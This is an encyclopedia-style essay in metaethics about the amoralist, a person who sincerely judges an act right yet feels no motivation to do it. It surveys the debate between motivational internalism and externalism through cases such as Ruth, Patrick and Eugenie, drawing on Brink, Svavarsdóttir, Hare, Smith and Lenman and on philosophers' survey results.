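# The amoralist, and whether an agent can know what is right and not care

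## The amoralist and the claims at stake

In moral philosophy, an amoralist is an agent who appears to make sincere moral judgments but has no motivation to act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is possible. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. If amoralists are possible, a famous argument that moral judgments are not beliefs fails in its usual form.

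Suppose Ruth agrees that she ought to give part of her salary to famine relief. She fully understands the argument and has the money, but she gives nothing. She doesn't feel guilty, and she doesn't plan to give later. If someone presses her, she says that giving would be the right thing to do and that she doesn't care.

Several more familiar kinds of people can behave just as Ruth does. A weak-willed person wants to give but wants a holiday more. A hypocrite says she ought to give only because the people around her expect it, and doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a similarly insincere speaker, an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge in a sorrowful voice that what he did was "wrong", hoping for a shorter sentence. An immoralist, such as Callicles in Plato's *Gorgias*, rejects morality itself. Callicles thinks that ordinary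 justice is a device the weak use to hold down the strong. Ruth, unlike the immoralist, accepts the moral verdict, but she ignores it.

A depressed woman may still believe everything she used to believe about famine but feel no pull to do anything about it, so she too seems to judge without being moved. But she also can't bring herself to answer her friends' letters or cook dinner. She has lost motivation in general, whereas Ruth pursues her own projects with energy and only her moral judgments leave her unmoved. Philosophers who deny that Ruth is possible often accept that the depressed woman is, and much of the recent literature consists of attempts to allow for the depressed woman while ruling out Ruth.

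### Internalism and externalism

Write J for "she judges that she morally ought to φ", where φ is any action, and M for "she has at least some motivation to φ". The two sides then hold:

- Motivational internalism: □(J → M). Necessarily, whoever makes the judgment has some motivation to act on it.
- Motivational externalism: ◇(J ∧ ¬M). Someone could make the judgment and have no motivation whatever to act on it.

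Externalists also explain how moral judgments move everyone else. A moral judgment moves a person when it combines with a further desire, such as a desire to do right or a concern for the people affected, and someone can make the judgment without having that desire. Externalists can agree that nearly everybody has it, but they deny the necessity expressed by the box in the first formula.

The box, which stands for necessity, makes internalism a strong claim. A single possible amoralist would refute it, even if none has ever lived, and no number of conscientious people would establish it. Most parties to the debate read the necessity as conceptual, a matter of what counts as a moral judgment, which is why they argue so much about imaginary people. The claim is modest in another respect, because it requires only some motivation. The weak-willed woman is not a counterexample, since she does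 want to give, even though other motives outweigh that desire.

Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, begin the case for internalism with ordinary expectations. If someone says that eating meat is wrong and then orders steak without any reluctance, listeners begin to doubt that she meant it. This is real evidence, but it is evidence about what people normally infer, and an externalist can explain the inference by saying that most people who bother to make moral judgments do care about morality.

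If the depressed woman still makes moral judgments, she refutes the simple formula. Many internalists therefore defend a weaker claim, conditional internalism, □((J ∧ C) → M), where C is a condition on the judge such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. Others defend communal internalism, according to which a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated herself, provided that such judgments motivate people in her community. This view rules out a whole society of people like Ruth, but not a lone one.

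The oldest strong version comes from Socrates. In Plato's *Protagoras* he argues that nobody willingly takes the worse course while believing that a better one is open to him, a thesis usually summarized as "nobody knowingly does wrong." This is much stronger than □(J → M). It rules out the weak-willed woman as well as Ruth, because on Socrates' account the judgment about what is best always outweighs other motives. J. L. Mackie found a similar idea in Plato's *Republic*, where philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good guarantees that they will pursue it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have uniformly given up the claim that moral judgment overrides other motives and kept, at most, the claim that it supplies some motive.

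### Three claims that cannot all be true

Internalism would be a small question about the word "judgment" if it did not collide with two other attractive claims:

1. Moral judgments are beliefs.
2. Moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them.
3. Beliefs alone never motivate anyone.

Any two of these claims count against the third. If moral judgments are beliefs, and beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, then moral judgments alone can't either, and it seems that someone could make one without being moved to act on it. If moral judgments do motivate people by themselves, and beliefs can't, then moral judgments must be something other than beliefs.

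The first claim is cognitivism. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. It needs cognitivism because realists also hold that people have moral beliefs and that some of these are true. So the second and third claims together threaten realism. This challenge draws on David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, which argues that morals "produce or prevent actions", that reason cannot do so, and that moral distinctions therefore do not come from reason. Later writers conclude from this that moral judgments are not beliefs, but scholars still dispute whether Hume drew that conclusion.

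The third claim, the Humean theory of motivation, is that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. In simple cases this looks obviously right. Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection won't go to the pharmacy for it unless she also wants the infection cured. The deeper argument for the theory appeals to what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so an empty doorstep counts against the belief that a parcel has come, whereas a desire is supposed to get the world to match it, so the empty doorstep is no objection to wanting the parcel. If beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, a single state that both represents the world and motivates action looks incoherent.

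Anti-Humeans reply that one state can have both directions of fit without incoherence if each concerns a different proposition. A virtuous person could be in a single state that is both a belief *that suffering ought to be relieved* and a desire *that it be relieved*. Anti-Humeans also offer examples, such as Russ Shafer-Landau's case of someone who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, trudges through a year of law school, and discovers during a summer of building work that what she loves is carpentry. Shafer-Landau argues that she never wanted to be a lawyer, so a false belief about her desires must have motivated her to enrol. A Humean can answer that she wanted the salary or her parents' approval. That answer is plausible here, but if Humeans may always posit another unnoticed desire, no example could count against their theory. The Humean theory remains the more popular one,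 and the case for it rests more on direction of fit than on examples like this.

Each of the main metaethical positions rejects or weakens one of the claims, and that choice implies an explanation of Ruth's case.

| Position | What it does to the three claims | What is going on with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivism | Drops 1: moral judgments are attitudes such as approval or intention | She lacks the attitude, so she isn't making the judgment |
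| Externalism | Drops 2 | She makes the judgment and lacks a desire that most people have |
| Anti-Humean internalism | Drops 3: some beliefs motivate by themselves | She has failed to believe or to see something |
| Conditional internalism, rationalist version | Weakens 2 to cover rational agents only | She makes the judgment and is irrational |

Noncognitivists usually add that Ruth is making an inverted-commas judgment, one that only reports what other people call right. Björklund and colleagues report that externalism is the most common choice among cognitivists. Shafer-Landau rejects two of the claims at once, because he thinks that moral beliefs can motivate on their own but don't always do so.

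The argument from claims 2 and 3 to noncognitivism has a gap that its users tend to miss. Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, points out that claim 2 concerns our concept of a moral judgment, while claim 3 reads most naturally as a report on human psychology. If claim 3 is only such a report, then human moral judgments happen not to be mere beliefs, but there could still be creatures whose moral judgments were beliefs that moved them. Noncognitivism, however, is normally a thesis about what moral language means. To support that thesis, the argument needs the much stronger premise that beliefs *could not* motivate alone, which we cannot establish by observing how people act.

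Eggers also thinks that claim 2 is stronger than noncognitivists need. They could say only that moral judgments have the potential to motivate by themselves. If mere beliefs lack even that potential, moral judgments still aren't mere beliefs. Ruth is a counterexample to the claim that moral judgments always motivate, but not to the claim that they can, which Shafer-Landau and other opponents of noncognitivism accept. A noncognitivist who makes only the weaker claim can accept that Ruth exists, but then has to rely entirely on the Humean premise.

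One can also keep all three claims. Jon Tresan compares moral judgments with planets. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but no special force inside it keeps it there; people just don't call a body a planet if it orbits nothing. Similarly, a belief might have no motivating force of its own, yet count as a *moral* judgment only when motivation from some source accompanies it. Claim 2 is then true if it means that judgment and motivation necessarily go together, but false if it means that the judgment produces the motivation. The three claims conflict only on the second reading. Tresan argues that the usual intuitions about people like Ruth support nothing stronger than the first, and if he is right, internalism alone tells us very little about whether moral judgments are beliefs.

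### Four theses with overlapping names

The word "internalism" covers several claims that are easily confused. Stephen Darwall distinguished judgment internalism from existence internalism in 1983, and most later writers use some version of his distinction. Moral rationalism is a different claim, but people often mistake it for one of these two.

- Judgment internalism, in the form at issue here, is motivational internalism: making a moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. It covers false judgments as well as true ones.
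- Existence internalism is the view that a moral fact or a reason holds for an agent only if it could motivate that agent under stated conditions, such as full information. It limits what can be a duty or a reason, whatever anybody happens to judge.
- Reasons internalism is the view that an agent has a reason to act only if the act is suitably linked to what she already cares about. Bernard Williams is its best-known defender.
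- Moral rationalism is the view that if an act is morally required of an agent, she has a reason to do it. It makes no mention of motives.

Ruth's case shows how these claims differ. Suppose that giving would serve nothing she cares about, and that no further facts or reflection would change this. A judgment internalist concludes that she doesn't really judge that she ought to give, and can leave open whether she ought to. An existence internalist about duties concludes that she has no duty to give; she may well have judged that she ought to, but if so, she was mistaken. A reasons internalist concludes that she has no *reason* to give, which by itself doesn't rule out a duty. A moral rationalist holds that if she has the duty, she has a reason, however little she cares. Together, the last two views imply that she has no duty to give, because the duty would require a reason that she cannot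 have.

Terminology varies in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats reasons internalism as one kind of existence internalism, while Björklund and colleagues use the two names for the same view and call the parallel claim about obligations "moral internalism".

Mackie's argument against objective values shows why the distinction matters. He held that anyone acquainted with an objective good would pursue it, because it would have a "to-be-pursuedness" somehow built into it. He found nothing like that in the world, and concluded that ordinary moral claims are attempts to state facts and are all false. His argument relies on a very strong existence internalism, which is a premise about moral facts, and a realist can reject it. She may say that the idea of a moral fact doesn't require that it move everyone who grasps it, and that people who are weak, ill or like Ruth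 can know the fact without being moved by it.

### How philosophers divide

Professional philosophers are split almost evenly between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers around the world, 41.0% of 1,429 respondents accepted or leaned toward internalism and 39.3% externalism, according to PhilPeople's results page *Moral motivation*. Another 11.7% were undecided, and 6.3% found the question too unclear to answer. Moral realism and cognitivism had clear majorities, at 62.1% and 69.3% in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. These figures amount to about 1,130 cognitivists and 560 externalists. Even if every externalist was a cognitivist, about half of the cognitivists have to deal with the three claims in some way other than accepting externalism, or haven't made up their minds.

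Metaethicists seem to answer this question much as other philosophers do. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) lists the answers on which specialists in a field differ most from other philosophers. For metaethicists, the list includes cognitivism but neither moral motivation nor moral realism. Excluding people who gave some other answer, 83.0% of metaethicists accept cognitivism, compared with 76.8% of other philosophers.

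Opinion has drifted toward externalism. In a narrower set of departments chosen to match an earlier survey from 2009, internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6% and externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%, enough to swap their places. (These shares are lower because they count people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.)

Some of those who picked neither side may hold one of the mixed views that have multiplied since. *Motivational Internalism* (Sharadin 2015), a review of an essay collection of the same name, describes two. Antti Kauppinen is an internalist about moral intuitions (the immediate sense that an act would be wrong) but an externalist about considered moral beliefs. John Mumm grants that Ruth makes real moral judgments but calls them second-class, because they don't coordinate blame, guilt and conduct, which is what moral judgments are for.

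## The externalist view that someone can judge an act wrong and not care

David Brink gave externalists their best-known argument in a 1986 article, *Externalist Moral Realism*, and developed it in his 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. It runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of someone who recognizes that morality requires something of her and still asks why she should care.
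2. If internalism is true, such a person is inconceivable, because recognizing a moral requirement already includes having some motivation to meet it.
3. So internalism is false.

Premise 2 relies on the conceptual reading of internalism, and premise 1 requires a rather unusual person. Brink, quoted in the blog post *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), says that the amoralist regards the demands as moral, "and not simply as conventional moral demands", yet remains unmoved. So she can't just be reporting what her neighbours call right. She must also doubt that she has any motive to be moral at all, not just that morality should come before her career, as Klassen points out in *The Case for Externalism in Moral Theory*.

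Brink is a moral realist who thinks moral facts are natural facts. His opponents argue that a person can be indifferent to any natural fact, so if nobody can be indifferent to a moral fact, there are no moral facts of the kind he believes in. Brink rejects internalism, so he can accept that people can be indifferent to natural facts without giving up his realism.

Brink also thinks that internalists dismiss a serious question. Philosophers have tried for centuries to explain why anyone should be moral. If the concept of morality already guaranteed a motive and a reason, the question would be confused, like asking why bachelors are unmarried. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* defends Brink here by separating two senses of "should". It would be silly to ask why one *morally* should do what one morally should, but the sceptic is asking for another kind of reason. An externalist has to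 look for that reason in what morality demands and what people are like, and may find that some people don't have one.

The sceptic's question, "why should I care at all?", makes sense even if none of Brink's historical examples asked it. Brink names Thrasymachus, from Plato's *Republic*, and the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Thrasymachus calls justice a vice and injustice a virtue because he thinks injustice pays. Klassen objects that this is an attempt to revise morality, whereas Brink needs someone who accepts morality and doesn't care about it. Glaucon and Adeimantus, who take over the argument from Thrasymachus, come closer, since they grant that justice is a virtue. But they ask whether we have *more* reason to be just than unjust, and an internalist can discuss that. The Fool says in his heart that there is no justice, so he isn't Brink's sceptic either.

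### Whether we can really imagine her

People can seem to imagine impossible things. Someone might try to imagine a mathematician discovering the largest prime number, and picture the applause and the headlines. There is no largest prime, so they have only pictured a mathematician who is *believed* to have found it. Perhaps something similar happens with Ruth. We picture a woman who says "giving would be right" at the appropriate moments, and we assume that we have pictured a moral judgment.

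In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman (1999) argues that Brink can't use the amoralist's conceivability to show that externalism is true, because she is conceivable only if it is true. Until externalists explain what her supposed judgment amounts to, we don't know what they are asking us to conceive. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't show that Ruth is impossible. It leaves each side with an intuition that the other doesn't accept.

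Externalists usually answer by pointing out that the amoralist understands moral words. Richard Joyce uses the case of Eugenie, a well-brought-up girl in the Marquis de Sade's work whom libertines corrupt. Afterwards she still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, and surely still knows what the words mean, but now the good repels her and the wicked attracts her.

In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich replies that someone can apply a word to the right things without understanding it. She borrows an example from Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he doesn't understand what a sofa is, because he has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. An amoralist might likewise sort acts into right and wrong without understanding what she is saying.

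Bromwich acknowledges an obvious difference between Albert, who says bizarre things about sofas, and Ruth and Eugenie, who can say perfectly sensible things about morality and lack only a tendency to act. To explain why this lack matters, Bromwich says, an internalist can draw on a further theory, such as the noncognitivist one that a moral judgment is itself a motivating attitude. That would avoid circular reasoning, but noncognitivists have often used internalism as a reason to believe noncognitivism, and they can't do that if they need noncognitivism to defend internalism against the example of Ruth.

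### Despair and listlessness

Other externalists prefer realistic cases. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker argued that despair, exhaustion and apathy can take away a person's desire for what is good while she still sees clearly that it is good. Alfred Mele gave a detailed case in 1996. A woman has looked after her ailing uncle for years because she believes that morality requires it. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she sinks into clinical depression. Mele says that she may still believe she is morally required to help her uncle and yet have no motivation left to do so.

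Mele (1997) targets a narrower view than Brink does, namely cognitivism combined with the claim that any belief that one is morally required to do something "constitutes motivation" to do it. He argues that listlessness could deprive any such belief of its motivating force. So if a belief that can lose its motivating force is not a moral belief, nobody has ever had a moral belief.

A defender of the combined view could say that the woman had a moral belief before the crash and is now in a different, weaker state. That would mean depression has changed her mind about what she owes her uncle, which is hard to believe. She would probably say that she ought to be helping him and feel terrible that she isn't. But her guilt is also a problem for Mele, because someone who feels guilty about neglecting her uncle hasn't entirely stopped caring about her duty and may still be faintly motivated to do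 it.

In *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011), Michael Cholbi argues that listlessness is a credible counterexample to internalism only if it is drawn from the actual disorder rather than a philosopher's sketch of it, and that the clinical evidence doesn't support the sketch. He concludes that depressed people don't refute internalism. If internalism is a conceptual claim, a merely possible patient who fit the sketch would be enough to refute it, so the clinical evidence can't settle the matter alone. But an externalist who appeals to a merely possible patient is relying on imagination again, which these cases were supposed to avoid.

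In any case, conditional internalists can make an exception for the depressed woman.

### Patrick, the moral cynic

The internalism that Sigrún Svavarsdóttir attacks in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999) exempts people with "motivational disorders that affect them more generally" (quoted in Skorupski 2001). She designed a case that this exception doesn't cover, in which her character Patrick has no such disorder.

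Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who faces political persecution. Patrick could help a similar stranger at no apparent risk to himself, but hasn't. When Virginia appeals to his compassion, he answers in a tired voice that the troubles of people he doesn't know are of no interest to him. When she argues that he has a moral obligation to help, he readily agrees but says he can't be bothered. She points out how little helping would require of him, and he answers that this isn't really the issue. Later he shows no regret. Patrick is otherwise honest and strong-willed, and he says he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago.

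Svavarsdóttir tells the story as an observer might, without stipulating what Patrick believes or wants, and asks how to explain his behaviour. An externalist can say that he believes he ought to help but has no desire to do what he ought. An internalist has to say either that he doesn't really make the judgment or that he has some motivation too weak to show. All these explanations fit what Virginia saw, but the internalist also has to hold that the externalist's explanation "cannot be the right conclusion to draw under any circumstances".

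Under Svavarsdóttir's principle about the burden of proof, whoever excludes an explanation that isn't obviously false or defective has to justify excluding it. An internalist can't do this simply by saying that the concept of moral judgment rules the explanation out, because the two sides disagree about whether it does. She would have to show that internalism follows from the best overall account of moral concepts, and until then she can't use internalism as a test for choosing between accounts. Philosophers have used it as such a test at least since 1937, when the noncognitivist C. L. Stevenson required any analysis of "good" to explain its "magnetism", its pull on whoever uses the word sincerely.

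This conclusion is weaker than Brink's. In a reply to her critics, Svavarsdóttir (2001) says that she finds the externalist explanations more plausible, but that her argument depends only on their being coherent enough to be considered.

Bromwich tries to use the same principle against externalists with the example of Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who hears the same appeal, agrees that she has an obligation, and helps. Bromwich argues that this time externalists are the ones who exclude an explanation, because they can't accept that Patricia's judgment *necessarily* motivated her. But they can accept that it did motivate her, perhaps even without help from any other desire. They deny only that it had to, and we can't tell from Patricia's behaviour whether it had to. Even if Bromwich were right, both sides would carry a burden of proof, and philosophers still couldn't take internalism for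 granted.

Johnson (2001) finds the real evidence in Virginia's behaviour. Virginia can see that Patrick has no wish to be moral, yet she keeps giving him moral considerations. Johnson says that if such considerations affected only people who already wished to be moral, Virginia might as well argue with a stone. Johnson concludes that her persistence makes sense only if she thinks moral considerations have motivating power of their own. Svavarsdóttir answers that many of us give up on people like Patrick. Those who persist may hope that the details of the persecution will move him, or may find it hard to believe that he has no moral commitment at all. This answer seems sufficient, since people also describe the effects of smoking to smokers who say they don't care, and they needn't believe that medical facts motivate by themselves.

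Svavarsdóttir also tries to explain why internalism seems so obvious. Being *committed* to morality does involve motivation, and she thinks internalists mistake this truth about commitment for one about every moral judgment. The mistake is easy to make because most people who make moral judgments are committed. Someone like Patrick is therefore baffling, and also rather chilling, since the suffering that moves other people to judge and to help does not move him. We may take our shock as a sign that the description of him makes no sense.

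### Why most people do care

Externalists deny that moral judgment guarantees motivation, so they have to explain why the two so often go together. Brink's explanation begins with sympathy, which Hume thought was deep-seated and widely shared. Moral demands are largely about other people's needs, so almost anyone who sympathizes with others will have some desire to meet those demands. Brink writes that moral motivation can therefore be widespread and predictable "even if it is neither necessary, nor universal, nor overriding".

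Parents also teach children to treat unfairness as a reason not to do something, and most children grow up wanting to be decent people. Svavarsdóttir explains moral motivation mainly by this wish, which she calls the desire to be moral. It is a desire for what a person thinks of as morally right or required. Suppose that someone with this desire becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong. She now believes that being moral requires her to stop, so she comes to want to. Patrick, who lacks the desire, could be convinced by the same argument and keep eating meat.

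Michael Smith objects that externalism attributes the wrong motive to good people, a concern for rightness instead of a concern for other people. Svavarsdóttir replies that a person can have both, and that someone who at first only wants to do right may come to care about honesty or other people's welfare for its own sake.

Lenman tests Brink's account by imagining a planet called Amorality. Skilled scientists in its universities' morality departments discover moral facts and publish them, but nobody considers these facts when deciding how to live. Lenman finds this preposterous, and thinks it shouldn't be if externalism is true. If Brink answers that the inhabitants would have to be unimaginably unlike human beings, then a single human amoralist ought to look preposterous too, and Brink can no longer use his original example.

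The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A trait can be so common that a population without it would be very strange, yet a few people can still lack it, as some lack colour vision. An externalist could also make the story less silly by supposing that the inhabitants' ancestors cared about right and wrong, and that the departments survived after the caring stopped, much as scholars still study the rules of heraldry. But that version relies on a community that once cared, which suggests that moral concepts may depend on somebody's caring at some time. That view is close to communal internalism.

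Zangwill (2006), in *The indifference argument*, thinks that externalists have spent too long on extreme characters, and argues instead from ordinary differences in how much people care. He once met a mercenary, a reflective and articulate man, who insisted that his work was really wrong, not just what people call wrong, but who wasn't very concerned about it. Zangwill also reports that he himself cares less about morality before his morning coffee. He thinks that in both cases the moral desire is itself weaker, rather than outweighed by a stronger desire, while the moral belief stays the same. The mercenary's desire is weaker than other people's, and Zangwill's is weaker than it is later in the day. Externalists can explain this simply, because they hold that the belief and the desire are separate states that can vary independently.

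Zangwill's cases have the advantage of being real and common, but they refute only a strong internalism on which the firmness of a moral belief determines how strong the accompanying desire is. Someone who isn't *very* concerned may still be slightly concerned, which is all the usual formula requires. In *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, Eggers argues that "to some extent motivated" is a much weaker claim than critics of internalism assume.

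Variation in people's motivation also doesn't show that they have a separate desire to be moral. Skorupski, who accepts that Patrick is possible, gives the example of a driver low on petrol who thinks "I should stop at the next station". On one occasion he pulls in, and on another, tired after hours at the wheel, he drives past. Something besides his judgment made the difference, but we needn't suppose that he had a special desire to do what he should on the first occasion and lacked it on the second. Moral judgments might similarly motivate by themselves much of the time and sometimes fail. So even if Patrick's case refutes internalism, it doesn't establish Svavarsdóttir's account of how everyone else is motivated.

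### Whether the wish to be moral is an optional extra

R. Jay Wallace (2001) raises a different worry about that account. He agrees that Patrick is possible and that Svavarsdóttir has defeated the internalism she set out to attack. But he thinks she makes the desire to be moral a "mere optional extra", like a taste for clams. Her account doesn't imply that those of us who have the desire, unlike Patrick, are responding *correctly* to what we judge. It leaves open the possibility that morality is a collective fetish, in which we care about something that doesn't deserve it. Copp (1991) had already made a related charge in *Moral realism*, that Brink's externalist realism can't explain the normativity of moral judgment, its authority over what we do.

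Wallace proposes that moral considerations are reasons, so anyone who deliberates correctly and is otherwise rational will have some motivation to act on them. Patrick is then either irrational, because he accepts that his duty to the stranger gives him a reason but fails to respond to it, or mistaken about reasons, because he accepts the duty but denies that it gives him any reason. Wallace thinks the second description fits Patrick better. He admits that his proposal can't serve as a neutral test of theories of moral judgment, because it assumes that morality gives people reasons, which the concept of morality doesn't guarantee.

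Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire can be psychologically contingent without being optional in Wallace's sense. Someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, ought to conclude *q*, even though it is a contingent fact about her whether she does. Similarly, it may be a contingent fact that people desire to be moral, and also true that they ought to desire it. Svavarsdóttir's theory describes the psychology of moral motivation, and she doesn't think a psychological theory should be expected to show that the motivation is justified.

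That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but Wallace has another objection. Someone who helps a stranger because it is right typically thinks that its being right justifies helping, whereas someone who reaches for a sweet needn't think that its sweetness justifies anything. An account that treats moral motivation as a desire for right acts, like a desire for sweet things, leaves out this difference. Svavarsdóttir concedes part of the objection and accepts that her account is incomplete. She tentatively suggests that people accept moral considerations as reasons only if they already have the desires and feelings that make up a commitment to morality. Patrick could then agree that he has a duty to help, but he couldn't sincerely agree that the duty gives him a reason. This again ties judgment closely to motivation, though the judgment is now about reasons rather than about right and wrong.

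## The view that the amoralist makes no real moral judgment

An older internalist answer to cases like Ruth's and Patrick's is that such people use moral words without making moral judgments. The best-known version comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare's example is the remark "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos." A father who says this to his daughter may really think that she should go, or he may only mean that people of their sort expect such visits. If he only means the latter, he is using "ought" as if it were in inverted commas, making no value judgment of his own but "alluding to the value-judgements of other people" (Hare, quoted in *Logic Fact and representation*, Rønnow-Rasmussen's 1993 study of Hare's philosophy).

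### Why Hare needs the inverted commas

Hare distinguishes between telling someone *that* something is the case and telling someone *to* do something. He thinks that moral words, in their main use, do the second job. They can also carry factual information, as when a community agrees on what makes a knife a good one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he defines their prescriptive meaning by their link to commands. His argument for the link runs roughly as follows:

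1. The main function of a moral judgment is to guide choices, which means answering the question "What shall I do?"
2. Only a command, or something that entails a command, can answer that question.
3. Purely factual premises never entail a command (Hare allows some exceptions, such as "if you want to get there by noon, take the train").
4. So a moral judgment in its main use entails a command and is not a pure statement of fact.

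If Ruth judges in this way that she ought to give, her judgment entails the command "Let me give." Hare thinks that anyone who accepts a sentence but rejects what it entails has misunderstood one of the two, and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command addressed to herself will carry it out if she can. Ruth has the money and keeps it. On his view, she must therefore be insincere, confused about the words, or using "ought" in some other sense. She seems honest and her English is fine, so Hare has to say that she is using "ought" in the inverted-commas sense, or she would refute his theory.

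Hare's theory requires Ruth to act, whereas internalists now usually require only that she have some motivation. Milevski, in *The challenge of amoralism*, calls Hare's view "act-internalism" and finds it implausibly strong. Even the weak-willed woman who buys a holiday is a problem for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare at first replied that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in an "off-color" way, without its full prescriptive meaning. Internalists who don't require action need the inverted-commas reading of "ought" only for people like Ruth.

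Speaking in inverted commas differs from both lying and irony. A criminal who lies to the judge by calling what he did "wrong" wants the judge to think that he condemns it. Ruth needn't be misleading anyone, since "giving would be right" may be her honest and accurate report of what decent people think. A waiter who sees a colleague pocket the shared tips and says "That was good of you" expects him to understand the opposite, whereas Ruth doesn't mean the opposite of what she says. Hare treats irony and the conventional use, in which a speaker praises something just because everyone else does, as separate ways of using moral words without evaluating anything.

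Hare also thinks that people can speak in inverted commas without realizing it. "I ought to do X" may mean that accepted standards require X, or it may only mean "I have a feeling that I ought to do X". Someone with a strict upbringing might feel a twinge about working on Sundays and mistake a report of that feeling for a moral judgment. So Ruth's insistence that she means *really* right doesn't settle whether she is making a moral judgment. A mistake about feelings wouldn't explain her case, though, since she doesn't seem to feel any such twinge.

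### Using a word correctly without having the concept

Michael Smith's version of the reply, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), doesn't require Ruth to be quoting anybody. According to Smith, the best we can say of amoralists is that they "try to make moral judgements but fail" (quoted in Bromwich). To explain how someone could fail while using the words correctly, he imagines a woman blind from birth who has always been attached to a machine that lets her feel, through her skin, how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone else, and the same properties of tomatoes and grass explain her use of the words and ours.

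Michael Smith compares the amoralist to a person who has been blind from birth but uses colour words reliably. Many philosophers deny that she has the concept of red, because they think that having it partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences under suitable conditions. Others think her reliable use is enough. Smith points out that describing how reliable she is can't settle the dispute, since both sides already accept that she is reliable and disagree about whether the concept requires anything more. Similarly, an amoralist can sort acts into right and wrong as well as her neighbours can, but an internalist who thinks that having moral concepts includes a disposition to be moved will say that sorting isn't enough.

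This shows that the amoralist's skill with moral language isn't enough to prove Brink right, but it doesn't show that moral concepts resemble colour concepts in the relevant way. The blind woman doesn't know what red looks like, and it is much harder to name anything Ruth doesn't know. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, criticizes a related comparison in Smith's theory of moral reasons. He argues that an agent's response to what seems morally desirable isn't a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. If he is right, Ruth's indifference may not be much like blindness.

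Lenman has a similar example about food. Alien scientists who have never eaten anything discover a property that turns out to belong to exactly the foods we find delicious. The scientists haven't been studying deliciousness, because they don't have that concept. This seems right about "delicious". However, a creature that nothing could poison might still understand what poison is, so we would need a further reason to think that "wrong" is more like "delicious" than like "poisonous".

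Bromwich tries to avoid relying on any special comparison between morality and the senses. She thinks someone could apply almost any word correctly without understanding it, as Burge's character Albert does with "sofa". Burge distinguishes minimal competence, which is using a word as other competent speakers do, from the greatest competence, which includes drawing distinctions and offering counterexamples that other speakers come to accept. An amoralist might have minimal competence with moral terms but lack full competence. Bromwich thinks externalists have to rule this out, because any gap in the amoralist's understanding could explain why she isn't motivated.

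But Ruth could do very well by Burge's standard. She could teach a course on the ethics of charity, find the flaw in a student's principle and get the class to agree with her. Incomplete understanding probably wouldn't stop her from making moral judgments, either. Albert surely believes there is a sofa in his living room, however odd his theory of sofas. Burge himself argues that a patient can have beliefs about arthritis while being wrong about what arthritis is. Bromwich doesn't claim to have shown what, if anything, the amoralist has misunderstood.

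### What else Ruth could mean

Lenman defends the inverted-commas reading mainly by asking externalists what Ruth could mean if she isn't reporting other people's views.

One externalist answer distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by using it. If a driver asks for petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner, the driver will assume it is open, but the passer-by can add "though it's closed today" without contradicting himself. Ronald Milo suggested in 1981 that "that's wrong" similarly conveys, in normal use, that the speaker isn't indifferent, but that this isn't part of its meaning. Finlay (2004), in *The Conversational Practicality of Value Judgement*, also treats the practical side of moral talk as conversational and defeasible. On this view, Ruth's "it would be right and I don't care" is surprising but consistent.

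Lenman asks what "that's wrong" means without the attitude. Milo answers that the act is wrong from the moral point of view, and Lenman asks whose point of view that is. If it belongs to conventionally good people, Ruth is speaking in inverted commas after all. If it belongs to people who are good by her own standards, we are back to internalism, and if they are good "from the moral point of view", the explanation is circular. Milo could appeal to an ideally rational person instead, but Lenman would ask the same question about "rational".

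An externalist could also say that "right" means something factual, such as "produces the most happiness". Then Ruth can believe that giving is right and not care. Lenman accepts that this is consistent but doubts that anybody means this by "right". Or the externalist could say that being right and producing happiness are the same property although the words differ in meaning, just as water is H₂O although "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Lenman replies that the externalist still has to say what "right" means, and he thinks nobody has given a plausible account that leaves motivation out.

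Lenman is asking for a lot. Philosophers have no agreed definition of "cause" either, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs about causes. An externalist can also partly explain the content of Ruth's judgment by what she infers from it, for instance that richer people ought to give more and that it would be fair to blame her. Lenman would want those judgments explained too, but every explanation of a basic concept has to stop somewhere.

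### A dissenter with nobody to quote

If the amoralist only reports what other people think, she shouldn't be able to disagree with all of them. Yet in Svavarsdóttir's full description, Patrick will take an independent stand on a controversial policy when drawn into a discussion. Joyce gives a stronger example in Eugenie, the corrupted girl from Sade. Even if everyone else in the world thought some pleasure permissible and she judged it wrong, she would still want it.

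Lenman answers that an atheist can think he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and may be right. Similarly, an amoralist can think that her neighbours have misread their own moral code, but she is still talking about their code and not endorsing it.

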